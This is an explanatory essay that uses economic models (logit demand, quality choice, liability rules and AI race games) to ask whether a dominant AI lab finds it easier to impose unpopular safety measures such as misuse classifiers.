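# Does market power make it easier for an AI lab to impose safety changes?

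## What the claim says and what would make it true

AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, decide with each release what the model will do and for whom. Some of these decisions annoy paying customers. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) records that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because, after testing, they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon.

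One such lab can put a classifier in front of its chatbot, which is a smaller automated system that checks requests or answers and flags those that fall under a restriction. The classifier protects anyone a released virus might reach, few of whom are the lab's customers, but the people it irritates are customers. For example, a graduate student working on vaccines asks an ordinary question about a viral protein, and the classifier wrongly flags it as dangerous and she gets a refusal. The lab can reduce the harm to her with a fallback, which sends flagged requests to a less capable model instead of refusing them, but she still gets less than she paid for.

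The argument is that market power makes safety changes easier to impose. Whether a lab turns on a safety filter may depend on whether customers who dislike it can go elsewhere. On this view, if the lab dominates its market, they will complain but stay. If it has close rivals, they will cancel, and a lab that expects this will leave the filter off or loosen it.

### The terms

A safety change is anything a lab does to its AI service to reduce harm, such as refusing requests, monitoring conversations, checking users' identities or retiring a model. People often cite OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o, which many users were fond of, as an example of the last. A safety change is unpopular if it makes the service less valuable to the users it affects, even if it benefits others enough to be well worth making.

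A company has market power when it can raise its price or worsen its terms without losing most of its customers, as a café beyond airport security can. How far the café can go depends on its customers' outside option, which is their best alternative to buying there, such as another café, a sandwich from home or waiting until they land. A chatbot user's outside option might be a rival lab's product, a free model or doing without.

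A switching cost is the money, time, data or habits a customer loses by moving to another supplier. A frequent flyer who changes airline gives up her points, and someone who changes chatbot may lose saved conversations and a feel for how to phrase requests. The margin is the price of a unit of service minus the cost of supplying it, so a $12 sandwich that costs the café $7 earns a margin of $5. The marginal user is close to leaving and would go if the service got slightly worse, like a café customer who already thinks $12 is a lot for a sandwich. An externality is a harm or benefit to people who are neither buyer nor seller, such as the noise of a night flight over a village or, on a much larger scale, a pandemic that somebody started with a chatbot's help.

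A dominant firm has lasting market power over a large share of a market. Being ahead for a few months is not enough, a distinction that matters because the lead in the AI industry changes so often. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, so its maker cannot enforce later restrictions. A common rule is a restriction that binds every competing lab at once, by law or by enforceable agreement.

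### Four conditions

For market power to help a lab impose an unpopular safety change, and for the change then to do any good, four things have to hold:

1. Users do not leave, or few of them do.
2. The lab can afford to lose those who leave.
3. The lab wants the measure enough to pay for it.
4. Users do not get the blocked service elsewhere.

A lab's ability to impose a safety change depends on whether users stay and whether it can bear the resulting loss. The lab must also be willing to impose the change. The effect of the change depends on what users can find elsewhere.

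Market power directly affects only a lab's ability to impose safety changes. A high profit margin gives the lab money to spare, but it also means the lab loses more profit with each customer who leaves. Nothing in the definition of market power makes a firm want to protect strangers. A dominant lab might be perfectly able to run the virus filter and never do so, while a small lab with worried staff might run it and go bankrupt.

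A filter's failure to prevent harm is easy to overlook because it may barely affect the lab's revenue. Suppose one user in a thousand leaves over the filter. The lab keeps nearly all its revenue, but if that user is the one who wanted the weapon, and he gets help from an open-weight model, the filter has prevented very little. The source of the market power also matters. If users stay out of habit or because their files are there, the lab can impose a filter on them even when equally capable models are free to download, but anyone with a strong enough reason will download one. The lab controls the capability itself only if users stay because no other model can do the job, and at least for as long as that remains true.

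### Whom a measure protects

Safety changes differ in who gets the benefit, and this goes a long way towards explaining who complains.

Some safety changes protect the user, such as refusing to give bad medical advice. These changes inconvenience the same people they are supposed to benefit, so users object only when they think the lab has misjudged them. Many adults will think so when they want a straight answer about a drug dose, because they consider themselves the better judge of what they can handle. The parent of a teenager who asks the same question may be grateful for the refusal.

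Measures against weapons or fraud protect third parties. The vaccine student was never going to make a weapon, so the filter affects her only when it blocks her by mistake. She may approve of it as a policy and still have good reason to move to a lab that doesn't have one. Because of this externality, users cannot be expected to choose the safer product for their own sake, so the argument from market power is strongest here.

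Other measures protect the lab itself, against lawsuits or against copying by rivals. One form of copying is distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on the answers of a better one; Simon Willison, on his weblog, quotes a call for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations". Users gain little from such limits and tend to resent them, but self-interest is enough reason for a lab to want them. If a lab puts up with complaints to stop copying, that shows it can impose a restriction, but it is almost no evidence of whether the lab would accept losses to protect anyone else.

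Real measures mix these. An identity check can keep children out, make fraudsters traceable and reassure the lab's lawyers, and the lab can choose which of these reasons to announce. The word "safety" is too broad to separate them. In one interview answer, Daniela Amodei, president of the lab Anthropic, applied it to chemical and biological weapons, cyber warfare, user wellness, child safety and election integrity (McDowell, 2026).

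### Four answers

People who have an opinion on whether dominance helps give roughly four answers. They disagree partly because they have different measures in mind.

One argument is that dominance gives a firm room for restraint. In *Zero to One*, the investor Peter Thiel wrote that "monopolists can afford to think about things other than making money" (the passage appears in Business Insider India's *Peter Thiel*, 2014). He argued that a firm in a crowded market has to squeeze out every efficiency, as when a small restaurant has a grandmother work the register, whereas Google could look after its staff and take its old motto, "Don't be evil", seriously without risking its existence. Thiel was writing about business in general, and his claim is that monopolists are able to show restraint. He offers Google's conduct as evidence that they are also willing to, but one company is not much evidence.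 Closer to AI, the economists Korinek and Vipra (2024) warn in *Concentrating Intelligence* that competition may lead developers to cut corners on safety research to get ahead. They add that if AI becomes dangerous enough, keeping people safe may have to take priority over keeping the market competitive, but they do not say that a monopolist would be careful.

The opposite answer is that dominance removes a lab's reason to care about safety. Its nearest source is the ordinary case against monopoly. A firm with market power can charge too much or sell goods of too low a quality, and quality suffers where customers find it hard to switch. If safety counts as part of quality, the same worry applies to it. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) sets out the case against monopoly before arguing that it doesn't fit AI. The paper responds to scholars including Tejas Narechania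 and Ganesh Sitaraman, who think AI has the features of a natural monopoly and want governments to act early. Some distrust of a single leader predates OpenAI. In a May 2015 message in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if AI was going to happen anyway, it seemed good for someone other than Google to do it first.

These two answers describe the same power. A firm whose customers cannot leave can give them a worse product, whether by adding a filter that protects other people or by no longer funding a safety team. Dominance therefore lets a lab skimp on safety that users want or impose safety measures they dislike. Whether it does either depends on the lab's goals.

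A third answer is that competition itself rewards safety. Amodei told her Stanford audience that most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, and that businesses do not want a model that invents facts or produces harmful answers. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, likewise describes guardrails against bioweapon instructions, leaked company secrets and hate speech as a selling point with corporate buyers. This is a seller's account of its own product, but the mechanism is plausible because a company often buys a chatbot for other people to use and is willing to pay for restrictions on those users.

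Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models this idea mathematically. One provider sells a model to several competing firms, which bear the cost of its accidents and can reduce them by paying for more safety training. Fewer accidents lower a firm's costs and help it win business from rivals, so the firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The provider may invest too little, because it does not collect the full gain. But Tsoy assumes that more safety investment never makes the model less useful, and leaves catastrophic risks aside. The analysis therefore applies to safety that customers want to buy, which does not include the virus filter. Amodei herself made this distinction when she discussed Anthropic's decision to hold back a model that was good at hacking. Customers wanted it, and she called telling them to wait "uncomfortable".

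The last answer is that only a common rule works. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading labs signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international means of slowing AI development. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to Fortune (2026). The signatories hold that no lab can ease off alone under "intense competitive pressure". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a situation in which each party does better by pressing on, whatever the other does, but both would prefer that both held back. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) makes a related case for labs to coordinate on safety research. It grants that there is some profit in safe AI but expects a race to distort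 labs' calculations about it.

The signatories were writing about the speed of development, so applying their argument to refusals or identity checks is an extension, though a natural one. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes one critic, Steven Sinofsky, formerly of Microsoft, who wrote, "It is their company. They could just stop." The article also mentions the older suspicion that big firms ask for safety rules to keep small ones out. If that suspicion is right, a common rule would itself be a source of market power.

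### Why AI markets may concentrate

The claim matters only if an AI lab could become dominant, and Korinek and Vipra give the main reasons to think one might. Training a large model is a high fixed cost, which the lab pays once regardless of how many people use the model. They cite an estimate of $130 million for the computing power used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023, and spending on computing for leading models had grown about threefold a year for fifteen years. Adapting the model to a particular use costs much less, and answering one more question costs very little. So the average cost falls as the number of users rises (economies of scale), and the same model can serve copy-editors, programmers and travel agents (economies of scope).

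The extreme case is a natural monopoly, where one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than two. In symbols, C(Q) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂), where C is the cost of supplying a given quantity and Q = Q₁ + Q₂. When two labs split a market, each has to pay for its own training.

Korinek and Vipra add two forces that could tip a market towards one firm. Users tend to stay with the product they already use, which protects incumbents, and a lab with better models can use them to build the next ones faster. In 2024 Google said that AI wrote more than a quarter of its new code, and Axios reports that by June 2026 the share at Anthropic was above 80 per cent. Every lab now has such help, so it widens a lead only if the leader's private models are better than everyone else's. Network effects, which mattered a great deal in social media, seem weak by comparison, because a chatbot is hardly more useful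 to one person when others use it too.

Whether paying for training twice drives a second lab out depends on how large the training cost is relative to the market. Goldstein and Salib use round figures of $1 billion for training, $5 billion for answering everyone's questions and $10 billion in revenue. If prices stayed fixed, the $5 billion left after answering the questions could pay for five separate training runs. If training cost $5 billion and revenue stayed the same, that money would pay for only one. Five is an overestimate, because real labs also spend heavily on research and run at a loss, and competition would push prices down. Korinek and Vipra think it is unclear whether training costs or the market will grow faster.

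Several things work against concentration. Korinek and Vipra described OpenAI's GPT-4 as far ahead in September 2023, but by November 2024 they counted sixteen labs with models that beat the original version. One of those labs, xAI, had reached the top three within seventeen months of its founding. Goldstein and Salib mainly point to fast followers. They cite an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given standard halves about every eight months. Each further gain at the frontier also takes much more computing power, so a lab that spends far less ends up only slightly behind. GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train. Less than two years later, the Chinese lab DeepSeek trained a better open-weight model for just over $5 million, though that figure excludes the research that made it possible.

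Even if one lab will eventually dominate the market, labs may neglect safety while they compete for that position. Korinek and Vipra note that digital platforms competed at a loss for years before the survivors could collect monopoly profits, and *Beyond Monoliths* (2025) attributes part of the current rush past safety work to the hope of capturing the whole market. A lab that is still competing for dominance has a strong reason to keep its users happy.

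If Goldstein and Salib are right, open-weight models match the frontier about six months late, and a leading lab can charge monopoly prices only for tasks that no open-weight model can yet do. The same limit should apply to unpopular restrictions. The lab would find it easiest to restrict its newest abilities, which in 2026 have included finding and exploiting security holes. A filter on those abilities to protect third parties might last about half a year. The lab would have the least power to restrict help with homework, companionship and questions about drug doses, because a free model is good enough for those uses.

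## What economic theory says a dominant firm loses by imposing an unpopular measure

When a lab turns on an unpopular filter, it loses profit equal to the number of customers who leave multiplied by the margin on each. Market power reduces the number who leave, because fewer users have a better alternative. It also raises the margin, because users without a better alternative will pay more. In a standard economic model, these two effects cancel out.

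### The loss per customer

Economists call the model logit demand. Each user attaches a number, called utility, to every available product and picks the product with the highest. Part of the utility is common to everyone and depends on quality and price. The rest is personal taste, which varies at random between users. Write the common part as v − αp, where v is quality, p is the monthly price and α is the utility a user loses for each extra dollar. The firm's share of potential users is then

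s = exp(v − αp) / (exp(v − αp) + K)

where K adds up the matching terms for everything else a user could do, including going without.

Suppose a filter lowers every user's utility by a small amount δ, and rivals don't change their prices. The firm's market share s falls by s(1 − s)δ, so it loses a fraction (1 − s)δ of its customers. A firm with a large share loses a smaller fraction of its customers because a smaller proportion of them are nearly indifferent between it and an alternative.

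A small price rise drives away a share α(1 − s) of the firm's customers per dollar. The firm loses its margin m on each of them but collects the increase from everyone who stays. At the most profitable price the gain and the loss are equal, so α(1 − s)m = 1 and the margin is 1/(α(1 − s)). This is the logit version of a general rule that the margin is higher when a price rise reduces sales less. Ellison (2022) derives the rule for any monopolist with one product in *Monopoly*, a set of MIT lecture slides.

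The profit lost per existing customer is the fraction who leave multiplied by the margin:

(1 − s)δ × 1/(α(1 − s)) = δ/α

The result does not depend on the firm's share of potential users. For example, let α be 0.05 per dollar and δ be 0.1, and compare a firm that has 80 per cent of potential users with one that has 5 per cent.

| | Dominant firm | Small firm |
|---|---|---|
| Share of potential users | 80% | 5% |
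| Customers who leave | 2% | 9.5% |
| Monthly margin per customer | $100 | about $21 |
| Profit lost per existing customer | about $2 | about $2 |
| Loss as a fraction of earlier profit | 2% | 9.5% |

The $2 is the price cut that would make up for the filter. If each extra dollar on the price lowers a user's utility by 0.05, a filter that lowers it by 0.1 is as unwelcome as a $2 price rise. Either firm could turn on the filter, cut its price by $2 and keep all its customers. Keeping the price the same and losing some customers would cost the firm about as much, because a small move away from the most profitable price barely changes profit.

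The dominant firm has more profit to absorb the loss. With 100 million potential users, it earns $8 billion a month before fixed costs, and the filter reduces that by $160 million. The small firm earns about $105 million and loses $10 million of it. If the small firm also has to spend $100 million a month on training new models, the filter turns a $5 million profit into a loss of about $5 million. So dominance makes the loss easier to survive, but it doesn't make the filter cheaper per user.

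The results above assume a small measure. Suppose instead that each user would pay $20 a month to avoid the measure, and that each firm resets its price after imposing it. The small firm loses about $13 of its $21 per customer, and the dominant firm loses nearly $20 of its $100. The dominant firm now loses more dollars per customer because the small firm had a smaller margin to lose, but the small firm is much closer to failing.

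### When the effects do not cancel

The cancellation also holds without logit demand. In *The Morality of Markets*, Dewatripont and Tirole (2023) prove a more general version, which they call an irrelevance result. They were examining the excuse that if one supplier refuses an immoral sale, a less scrupulous one will make it. In their model, each firm chooses a price and a level of ethical conduct, and customers may dislike the conduct, as an official who wants a bribe dislikes an honest contractor. Customers respond to the net price, which is the price plus the dollar value of the annoyance the conduct causes. A firm that adds $2 of annoyance can keep purchases unchanged by cutting its price by $2. The ethical choice therefore costs the firm $2 per customer, plus the expense of implementing it, regardless of how much competition the firm faces.

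The firm also makes the same choice in both kinds of market if it values its good conduct in proportion to its sales. Such a lab considers a filter on two million users twice as good as a filter on one million. It weighs a fixed benefit per user against a fixed cost per user, and the number of rivals affects neither.

Competition doesn't always lower margins, either. It does in logit models, and *Multinomial Logit Market Share Models* shows that existing brands cut their prices when a new brand enters. But in the broader class of models in *Price-Increasing Competition*, two firms may charge more than a single firm would if having a choice makes each firm's customers less sensitive to price. Each firm then has a high margin and few customers close to leaving, and the filter still costs it $2 per customer.

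The result fails when firms cannot change their prices. Suppose custom or a regulator fixes the margin of both firms in the example at $20 per customer. The dominant firm still loses 2 per cent of its customers and the small one 9.5 per cent, but the filter now costs the dominant firm 40 cents per customer and the small firm $1.90. Dewatripont and Tirole (2019), in an earlier version of their paper, suggest that medical fees, app stores and franchises often work like this, and they find that more competition then leads to worse conduct. A free chatbot is a likely example, because its maker cannot win back an annoyed user by cutting the price below zero. If a dominant lab and a small one earn the same amount from each free user, such as through advertising, the dominant lab can impose a filter at a lower cost per user.

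Another exception concerns firms that are more ethical than their rivals. When competition is intense enough, such a firm would lose money by following the policy it prefers. Dewatripont and Tirole find that it ends up imitating less ethical competitors to break even, as does a non-profit that has to match its revenue to its costs. They think sheltering ethical suppliers from this pressure works better than weakening competition policy for everyone.

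They also assume that better conduct costs a firm in proportion to its output. Part of the cost of an AI filter fits this assumption, because the classifier has to read every request, but the cost of building the filter doesn't depend on output. If a team of researchers and testers costs $20 million a month, that comes to 25 cents for each of the dominant firm's 80 million customers and $4 for each of the small firm's 5 million. But this advantage comes from size, and a lab could have it while earning thin margins.

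A lab with several products also has more room to annoy users of any one of them. Ellison shows that a monopolist selling two similar products sets higher margins than the single-product rule implies, because some of the customers who abandon one buy the other. *Multiproduct-Firm Oligopoly* (Nocke and Schutz, 2016) extends the analysis of price competition to rival firms with many products, under logit and related forms of demand. By the same reasoning, a user who leaves a lab's filtered flagship model for its cheaper one is still a customer, though a less profitable one.

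So far we have assumed that customers know which firm imposed the filter. *Do market forces erode moral actions?* (Baland and Ferroni, 2026) instead assumes that they observe only the industry's average conduct. With n equal firms, each firm's conduct moves that average by only 1/n. When customers like ethical conduct, competition then makes conduct worse, because a firm pays the full cost of behaving well but gets only a fraction of the credit. When customers dislike it, competition makes conduct better. A monopolist that monitors conversations bears the full $2 of customer annoyance, while one of ten firms that does so bears 20 cents and the other nine share the rest.

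This version fits refusals badly because users can easily see them. It better fits monitoring and background safety testing, the latter of which users would probably welcome if they knew who did it. Ponthiere and Stevens (2025), in *The morality of markets. A critique*, also doubt that markets transmit moral values intact. They argue that imperfect transmission leads to too little moral action even where some suppliers are highly ethical.

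### Captive users and marginal users

In the worked example, every user disliked the filter equally. Real users differ in how much they dislike it, and the firm's loss depends heavily on which of them object.

In 1975 the economist Michael Spence analysed a monopolist that chooses its product's quality as well as its price. The price has to be low enough to keep the marginal buyer, so an improvement is worth making only if it raises what that buyer will pay. Other buyers may value the improvement far more, but they would have stayed anyway and they pay the same price. In Ellison's formal statement of the comparison, a monopolist improves quality until the last improvement costs as much per unit as it is worth to the marginal buyer, whereas someone maximising everyone's welfare would use its average value to all buyers.

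For example, suppose a lab has 100 users who each pay $50 a month, and ignore the cost of serving them. Half the users have built their work around the product and would pay up to $80. The other half would leave at any price above $50. A new filter keeps flagging the technical work that the captive half do, which lowers the value of the service to them by $15 a month, but it doesn't affect the rest. The captive users still get $65 of value for $50, so they stay. The filter therefore reduces the value users get by $750 a month in total without reducing the lab's profit.

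Suppose the lab could offer a protection, such as a stronger safeguard against leaks of private conversations, at a cost of $1 per user. The captive half value it at $15 each and the others don't value it at all. The protection would create $750 of benefit for $100, but the lab cannot charge more for it without losing the marginal half. Serving only the captive users at their new limit of $95 would bring in $4,750, less than the $5,000 the lab makes now. So the lab doesn't offer the protection, and the captive users stay without it.

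Even a dominant lab has a problem if the users who hate a safety filter are marginal users, the ones closest to leaving. The lab may lose less by imposing a measure that a thousand locked-in engineers resent than one that irritates fifty casual users who have a free alternative. The number of complaints is therefore a poor predictor of what the lab will lose, because the people who complain most may be those who have invested the most in the product and are least able to leave.

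The distortion disappears when buyers are identical. Ellison notes that a monopolist then chooses the best quality for them, because the marginal buyer values quality as much as the average buyer does. Spence worried that market prices don't show how much captive customers value quality. A regulator trying to correct a monopolist's choice would have to find out the average valuation some other way, which is hard. Spence suggested that limits on a firm's rate of return might have some appeal when quality can vary.

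Weyl's *A Price Theory of Multi-Sided Platforms* extends the point to products whose users affect one another. A profit-maximising platform considers these effects only as far as they matter to marginal users. A rule against scams on a messaging service could protect millions of loyal users and still be worth little to the service's owner if the users about to leave are not the ones getting scammed.

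Spence's analysis covers only buyers, though. An engineered virus would also infect non-customers, and the lab will consider the harm to them only if it has a reason other than demand.

### What firms do with spare profit

An owner could impose an unpopular measure because he wants it himself, if the firm has the money to act on his wishes. The best-known version of this argument began with Gary Becker's *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957), which treated prejudice as a preference that employers pay to act on. His encyclopedia article *Discrimination, Economic* defines the intensity of a prejudice as the amount of money a person will give up to indulge it. An employer who avoids hiring women, for instance, has to pay more for equally skilled men.

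Unprejudiced employers therefore have lower costs. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (1999) summary of the theory, they eventually drive the others out of business in a perfectly competitive market, but an employer who faces little competition can go on discriminating indefinitely. Researchers have since tested the theory on several industries. The same reasoning applies to an employer who wants to protect strangers, because competition removes any practice that costs money and doesn't please customers, whatever the motive.

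Baumol and Batey Blackman (1992) argue in *Perfect Markets and Easy Virtue* that a firm under perfect competition earns just enough to stay in business, so it cannot cover its costs if it pays for a social aim its rivals ignore. Shleifer (2004), in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, describes a milder effect, in which no firm goes bankrupt. When bad conduct is cheaper, competition lowers prices and owners' incomes, and people with lower incomes spend less on ethical behaviour, as they do on other things. Shleifer adds that competition also makes societies richer over time, which may raise their willingness to pay for ethical behaviour.

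Small firms do not always have thin margins. *Competition and Misconduct* (Thanassoulis, 2022) finds, in a model, that markets with many small firms can resist misconduct if firms respond to new entrants by moving into niches, or if the dilemma of whether to engage in misconduct provokes an emotional reaction. A small AI company that sells to hospitals may have loyal customers and decent margins, and so more freedom to impose safety changes than its share of the whole market implies.

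Becker's theory shows that a monopolist can survive while paying for an expensive preference, but not that the preference costs him any less. Alchian and Kessel (1962), in *Competition, Monopoly, and the Pursuit of Pecuniary Gain*, were puzzled that monopolies in Becker's data discriminated more than competitive firms did. Becker had not thought that this needed explaining, according to the Fraser Institute's *The Essential UCLA School of Economics* (2023). But a monopolist who gives up a dollar of profit is a dollar poorer, like anyone else. If he could sell the firm, a buyer who cared only about money would offer more for it than its profits under his management are worth. In an open market for companies, monopolies should therefore tend to end up with the owners who get the most profit from them.

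Alchian and Kessel's answer to the puzzle was that monopolists often cannot keep all the profit they could earn. Governments often grant a monopoly and then limit its profits, as they do with electricity companies. A large firm that won its position fairly may still fear an antitrust case if it looks too rich. Once profits reach the limit, the owner cannot take home an extra dollar, so he may as well spend it inside the firm on thick carpets, pleasant colleagues, job security or gifts to charity. Alchian and Kessel noted that monopolists need not have different tastes from anyone else. Monopolists "pay less for their actions" because they could not have kept the money they give up.

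In a comment published with the paper, Becker gave a numerical example. A firm with $100 of capital could earn $10 a year from its monopoly, but the government lets it keep only $5. Its managers would prefer to have the other $5 in cash, but since they can't keep it, they spend it on things they enjoy, which are worth $3 to them. Managers who enjoy protecting the public might spend some of the money on that.

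Unlike the logit model, this mechanism would make safety cheap for a dominant lab, but only if the lab is at its profit limit. Alchian and Kessel point out that a regulated company losing money has every reason to be efficient, because its owners keep each dollar it saves. Labs that spend more than they earn are in that position. The argument would begin to apply to a lab so profitable that it feared being broken up, and such a lab would have a particular reason to spend on safety measures that politicians notice.

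A dominant firm might also give up profit for something other than safety, such as an easier life. In 1935 the economist John Hicks wrote that "the best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life", a line that Alchian and Kessel quote. He reasoned that profit often changes little near its maximum, so a monopolist who dislikes effort loses very little by stopping short of it. An unpopular safety change takes effort, because someone has to build it, defend it to angry customers and fix its mistakes. A monopolist who wanted to avoid that work would probably leave the filter off, and might let the security team shrink as well.

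Peter Thiel's remark about what monopolists can afford is therefore correct but incomplete. Becker's theory suggests that market power removes the competitive pressure that pushes careful people out, but market power does nothing to select careful people in the first place.

### When size gives a firm a reason to act

Size can also give a firm a selfish reason to prevent accidents. Baland and Ferroni mention the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests as cases where one company's misconduct damaged a whole sector's reputation. A firm with most of a sector's customers bears most of that damage, whoever caused it.

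Suppose an accident with an AI model would cost the whole industry L, through lost customers and new restrictions, and that each firm bears a part of this equal to its share s. Suppose also that a filter works only on the traffic of the firm that installs it. If every firm used the filter, the monthly risk of an accident would fall by Δ, so a single firm can cut it by Δs. The firm's expected gain is the cut in risk multiplied by its part of the loss:

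Δs × sL = Δs²L

The cost comes from the logit model. With M potential users, the firm has Ms customers and loses δ/α on each, which makes Msδ/α. The gain grows with the square of the firm's share and the cost only in proportion to it, so the filter pays for itself when

s > Mδ/(αΔL)

Suppose M is 100 million, L is $40 billion, the filter would cut the risk by one percentage point a month if everyone used it (Δ = 0.01), and the cost is still $2 per customer. The threshold is then a market share of one half. The firm with 80 per cent of the market would gain $256 million a month from the filter and pay $160 million, so it adopts it. The firm with 5 per cent would gain $1 million and pay $10 million, so it does not.

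These numbers are illustrative, and the answer is very sensitive to them. A firm with a quarter of the market would act if L were $80 billion, but even a complete monopolist would leave the filter off if L were $10 billion. No one knows the right values for AI. Δ is the most uncertain because the filter may only send a dangerous user to another lab, which would reduce risk by less than the formula assumes. The formula also includes only the industry's losses. A pandemic could do far more than $40 billion of damage to everyone else, and a purely selfish monopolist would ignore all of it.

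With the original values, no firm installs the filter in a market of twenty firms with 5 per cent each. Yet if all twenty did, the industry would gain $400 million a month and pay at most $200 million. A common rule would make all twenty install it without any firm being dominant. The filter should also cost each firm less than the $2 per customer it loses when it acts alone, because annoyed users could no longer move to an unfiltered rival. Models of races to build advanced AI contain a similar problem, except that the firms are competing to finish first.

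Dominance matters in this calculation only because the damage spreads to other firms. Suppose instead that an accident damages only the reputation of the firm whose model was involved, and costs that firm a fixed sum R. The gain is now ΔsR and the cost is still Msδ/α, so the share cancels. A firm of any size installs the filter if R is more than $20 billion. A small firm therefore has the same motive as a large one if both would lose the same amount. But a small firm would often lose less. It cannot lose more than it is worth, and if reputational damage drives away the same fraction of any firm's customers, the large firm again has the stronger motive.

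In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) argue that market forces often push firms towards safety even without lawsuits, since sales may fall if a product hurts people. For many kinds of product, they doubt that liability brings enough benefit to justify its cost. Fear of lost sales is a much weaker motive when a product injures strangers, and they treat liability to strangers as a separate matter.

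### Liability and market power

A law that makes firms pay for accidents could supply the missing motive directly. Polinsky and Rogerson (1983), in *Products Liability, Consumer Misperceptions, and Market Power*, ask how such a law should work when customers underestimate a product's danger and its seller may have market power. They compare strict liability (the firm pays for all the harm its product does), negligence (it pays only if it was careless), and no liability.

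Suppose a product has a 1 per cent chance of causing its user a $1,000 loss. The expected harm is $10, but users believe it is $4. The firm could halve the risk for $3 per unit. This would prevent $5 of harm, so the precaution is worth taking, but users would pay only $2 more for it. A firm without liability therefore skips it. Under strict liability, the firm takes the precaution because spending $3 saves it $5 in damages. Polinsky and Rogerson find that firms under strict liability choose the right level of accident risk with or without market power.

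A firm with market power charges too much and sells too little, and strict liability does not correct this. If the firm's market power is large enough, a negligence rule works better. The firm still takes the precaution, to avoid being found careless, but users now bear the remaining $5 of expected harm and believe it is only $2. This mistake leads them to buy more, which partly offsets the shortfall in sales. With still more market power, having no liability may be better than a negligence rule. The firm then takes too little care, but the benefit from the extra sales can exceed the harm from the additional accidents.

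The case for leniency toward a dominant firm depends on the buyers being both the people at risk and the people who benefit from buying more. It largely disappears for a virus filter, because strangers bear the risk from each extra sale and get none of the benefit. Strict liability also has a weakness here, because a firm cannot pay out more than it has. A lab worth $50 billion can lose at most $50 billion over a pandemic that does $5 trillion in damage. A dominant lab would be worth more, so it would have more to lose from the same lawsuit.

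## Models of competing AI labs

Most economic models of competing AI labs leave out the customers who might object to a safety filter. In these models, labs divide their money, staff and computing power between speed, which brings a more capable AI system sooner, and safety, which makes a disaster less likely. A lab that puts more into safety falls behind, and the models differ on how strongly this pushes labs to neglect safety.

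A virus filter differs from slower development because it acts on a finished model and drives away customers instead of delaying the lab, and the lab can switch it off in an afternoon. Some of the reasoning about races still applies. In both cases a lab accepts a competitive disadvantage to reduce a harm that falls mainly on other people, and the disadvantage would be smaller if its rivals did the same. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also notes that a lab that delays a release for more testing may lose market share to less cautious competitors. But the size of the disadvantage doesn't carry over, because in a race it depends on what a head start is worth, whereas with a filter it depends on how many users mind and what else they could use.

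### The original race

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, which is how fast it could go without precautions. It chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI turns out safe. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level. The highest score wins, but a disaster leaves every team with nothing.

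Teams in the model also differ in enmity, which is how much they mind losing to each other. A team with zero enmity values a rival's safe victory as much as its own, while a team with an enmity of one gets nothing from a rival's safe victory. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which uses a similar set-up, suggests that enmity might be low because a disaster could wreck the wider economy that the losing firms depend on.

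Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and each values a rival's safe victory half as much as its own. The leader can then choose a safety level of 0.4 without being overtaken. To overtake it, the rival would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.2, which would give it about a 0.2 chance of a safe victory. If the rival stays behind, it gets half the value of a 0.4 chance, which is also 0.2, so it has no reason to rush. If the leader chose a higher safety level, the rival would overtake it. With a lead of 0.5, the leader could take every precaution.

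A team with a big lead can therefore take more precautions and still win, and in this respect the model supports the argument that dominance gives a firm room for restraint. The equilibria in *Racing to the precipice* also become more dangerous with more teams and more enmity between them, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. More surprisingly, they become more dangerous when teams know more about each other, because a team that knows it is slightly behind can work out how much safety it has to give up to win.

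### More labs sharing the same resources

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study how the number of labs affects the way they divide limited resources between speed and safety. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. In their model, spending on speed improves a lab's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety lowers the risk that AGI causes a disaster but delays its arrival. If more labs share the same total resources, they spend a larger share of that total on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a disaster.

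A simpler, hypothetical contest shows why. In it, n identical labs split a fixed pool of resources equally. Each lab's chance of winning is its share of total spending on speed, and its chance of a safe result is the fraction of its own resources that it spends on safety. A lab gets nothing if it loses, or if it wins and causes a disaster. In equilibrium, each lab spends a fraction (n − 1)/(2n − 1) of its resources on speed, which is a third with two labs, two fifths with three and nearly half with ten.

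A lab with one equal rival has a 50 per cent chance of winning. If it raises its speed by 1 per cent, that chance goes up by about 0.5 per cent, to 50.25 per cent. With nine equal rivals, its chance starts at 10 per cent and goes up by about 0.9 per cent, to 10.09 per cent. The percentage increase is larger because the lab's rivals start with more of the total chance of winning, so it has more to gain from them. In the logit calculation, a similar factor cancelled out of the cost in dollars. It doesn't cancel here because a racing lab compares percentages. The lab would lose everything it has in a disaster, however much that is, so it weighs a percentage change in its chance of winning against a percentage change in its chance of surviving.

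Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identify a critical number of labs above which the expected value of reaching AGI turns from positive to negative, even for the lab that gets there, yet the labs race anyway. Suppose five equally matched labs are racing, the winner of a safe race gains 10, and there is a 15 per cent chance of a disaster in which every lab loses 100, including any that dropped out. The expected value of winning is 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, so each lab would prefer that nobody built AGI. But a lab that drops out still expects to lose 15, because the other four carry on, while one that stays in expects to lose 13.3. In an article by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where she and Bueno de Mesquita work, Dziuda explains that labs race in this situation "because other firms are racing".

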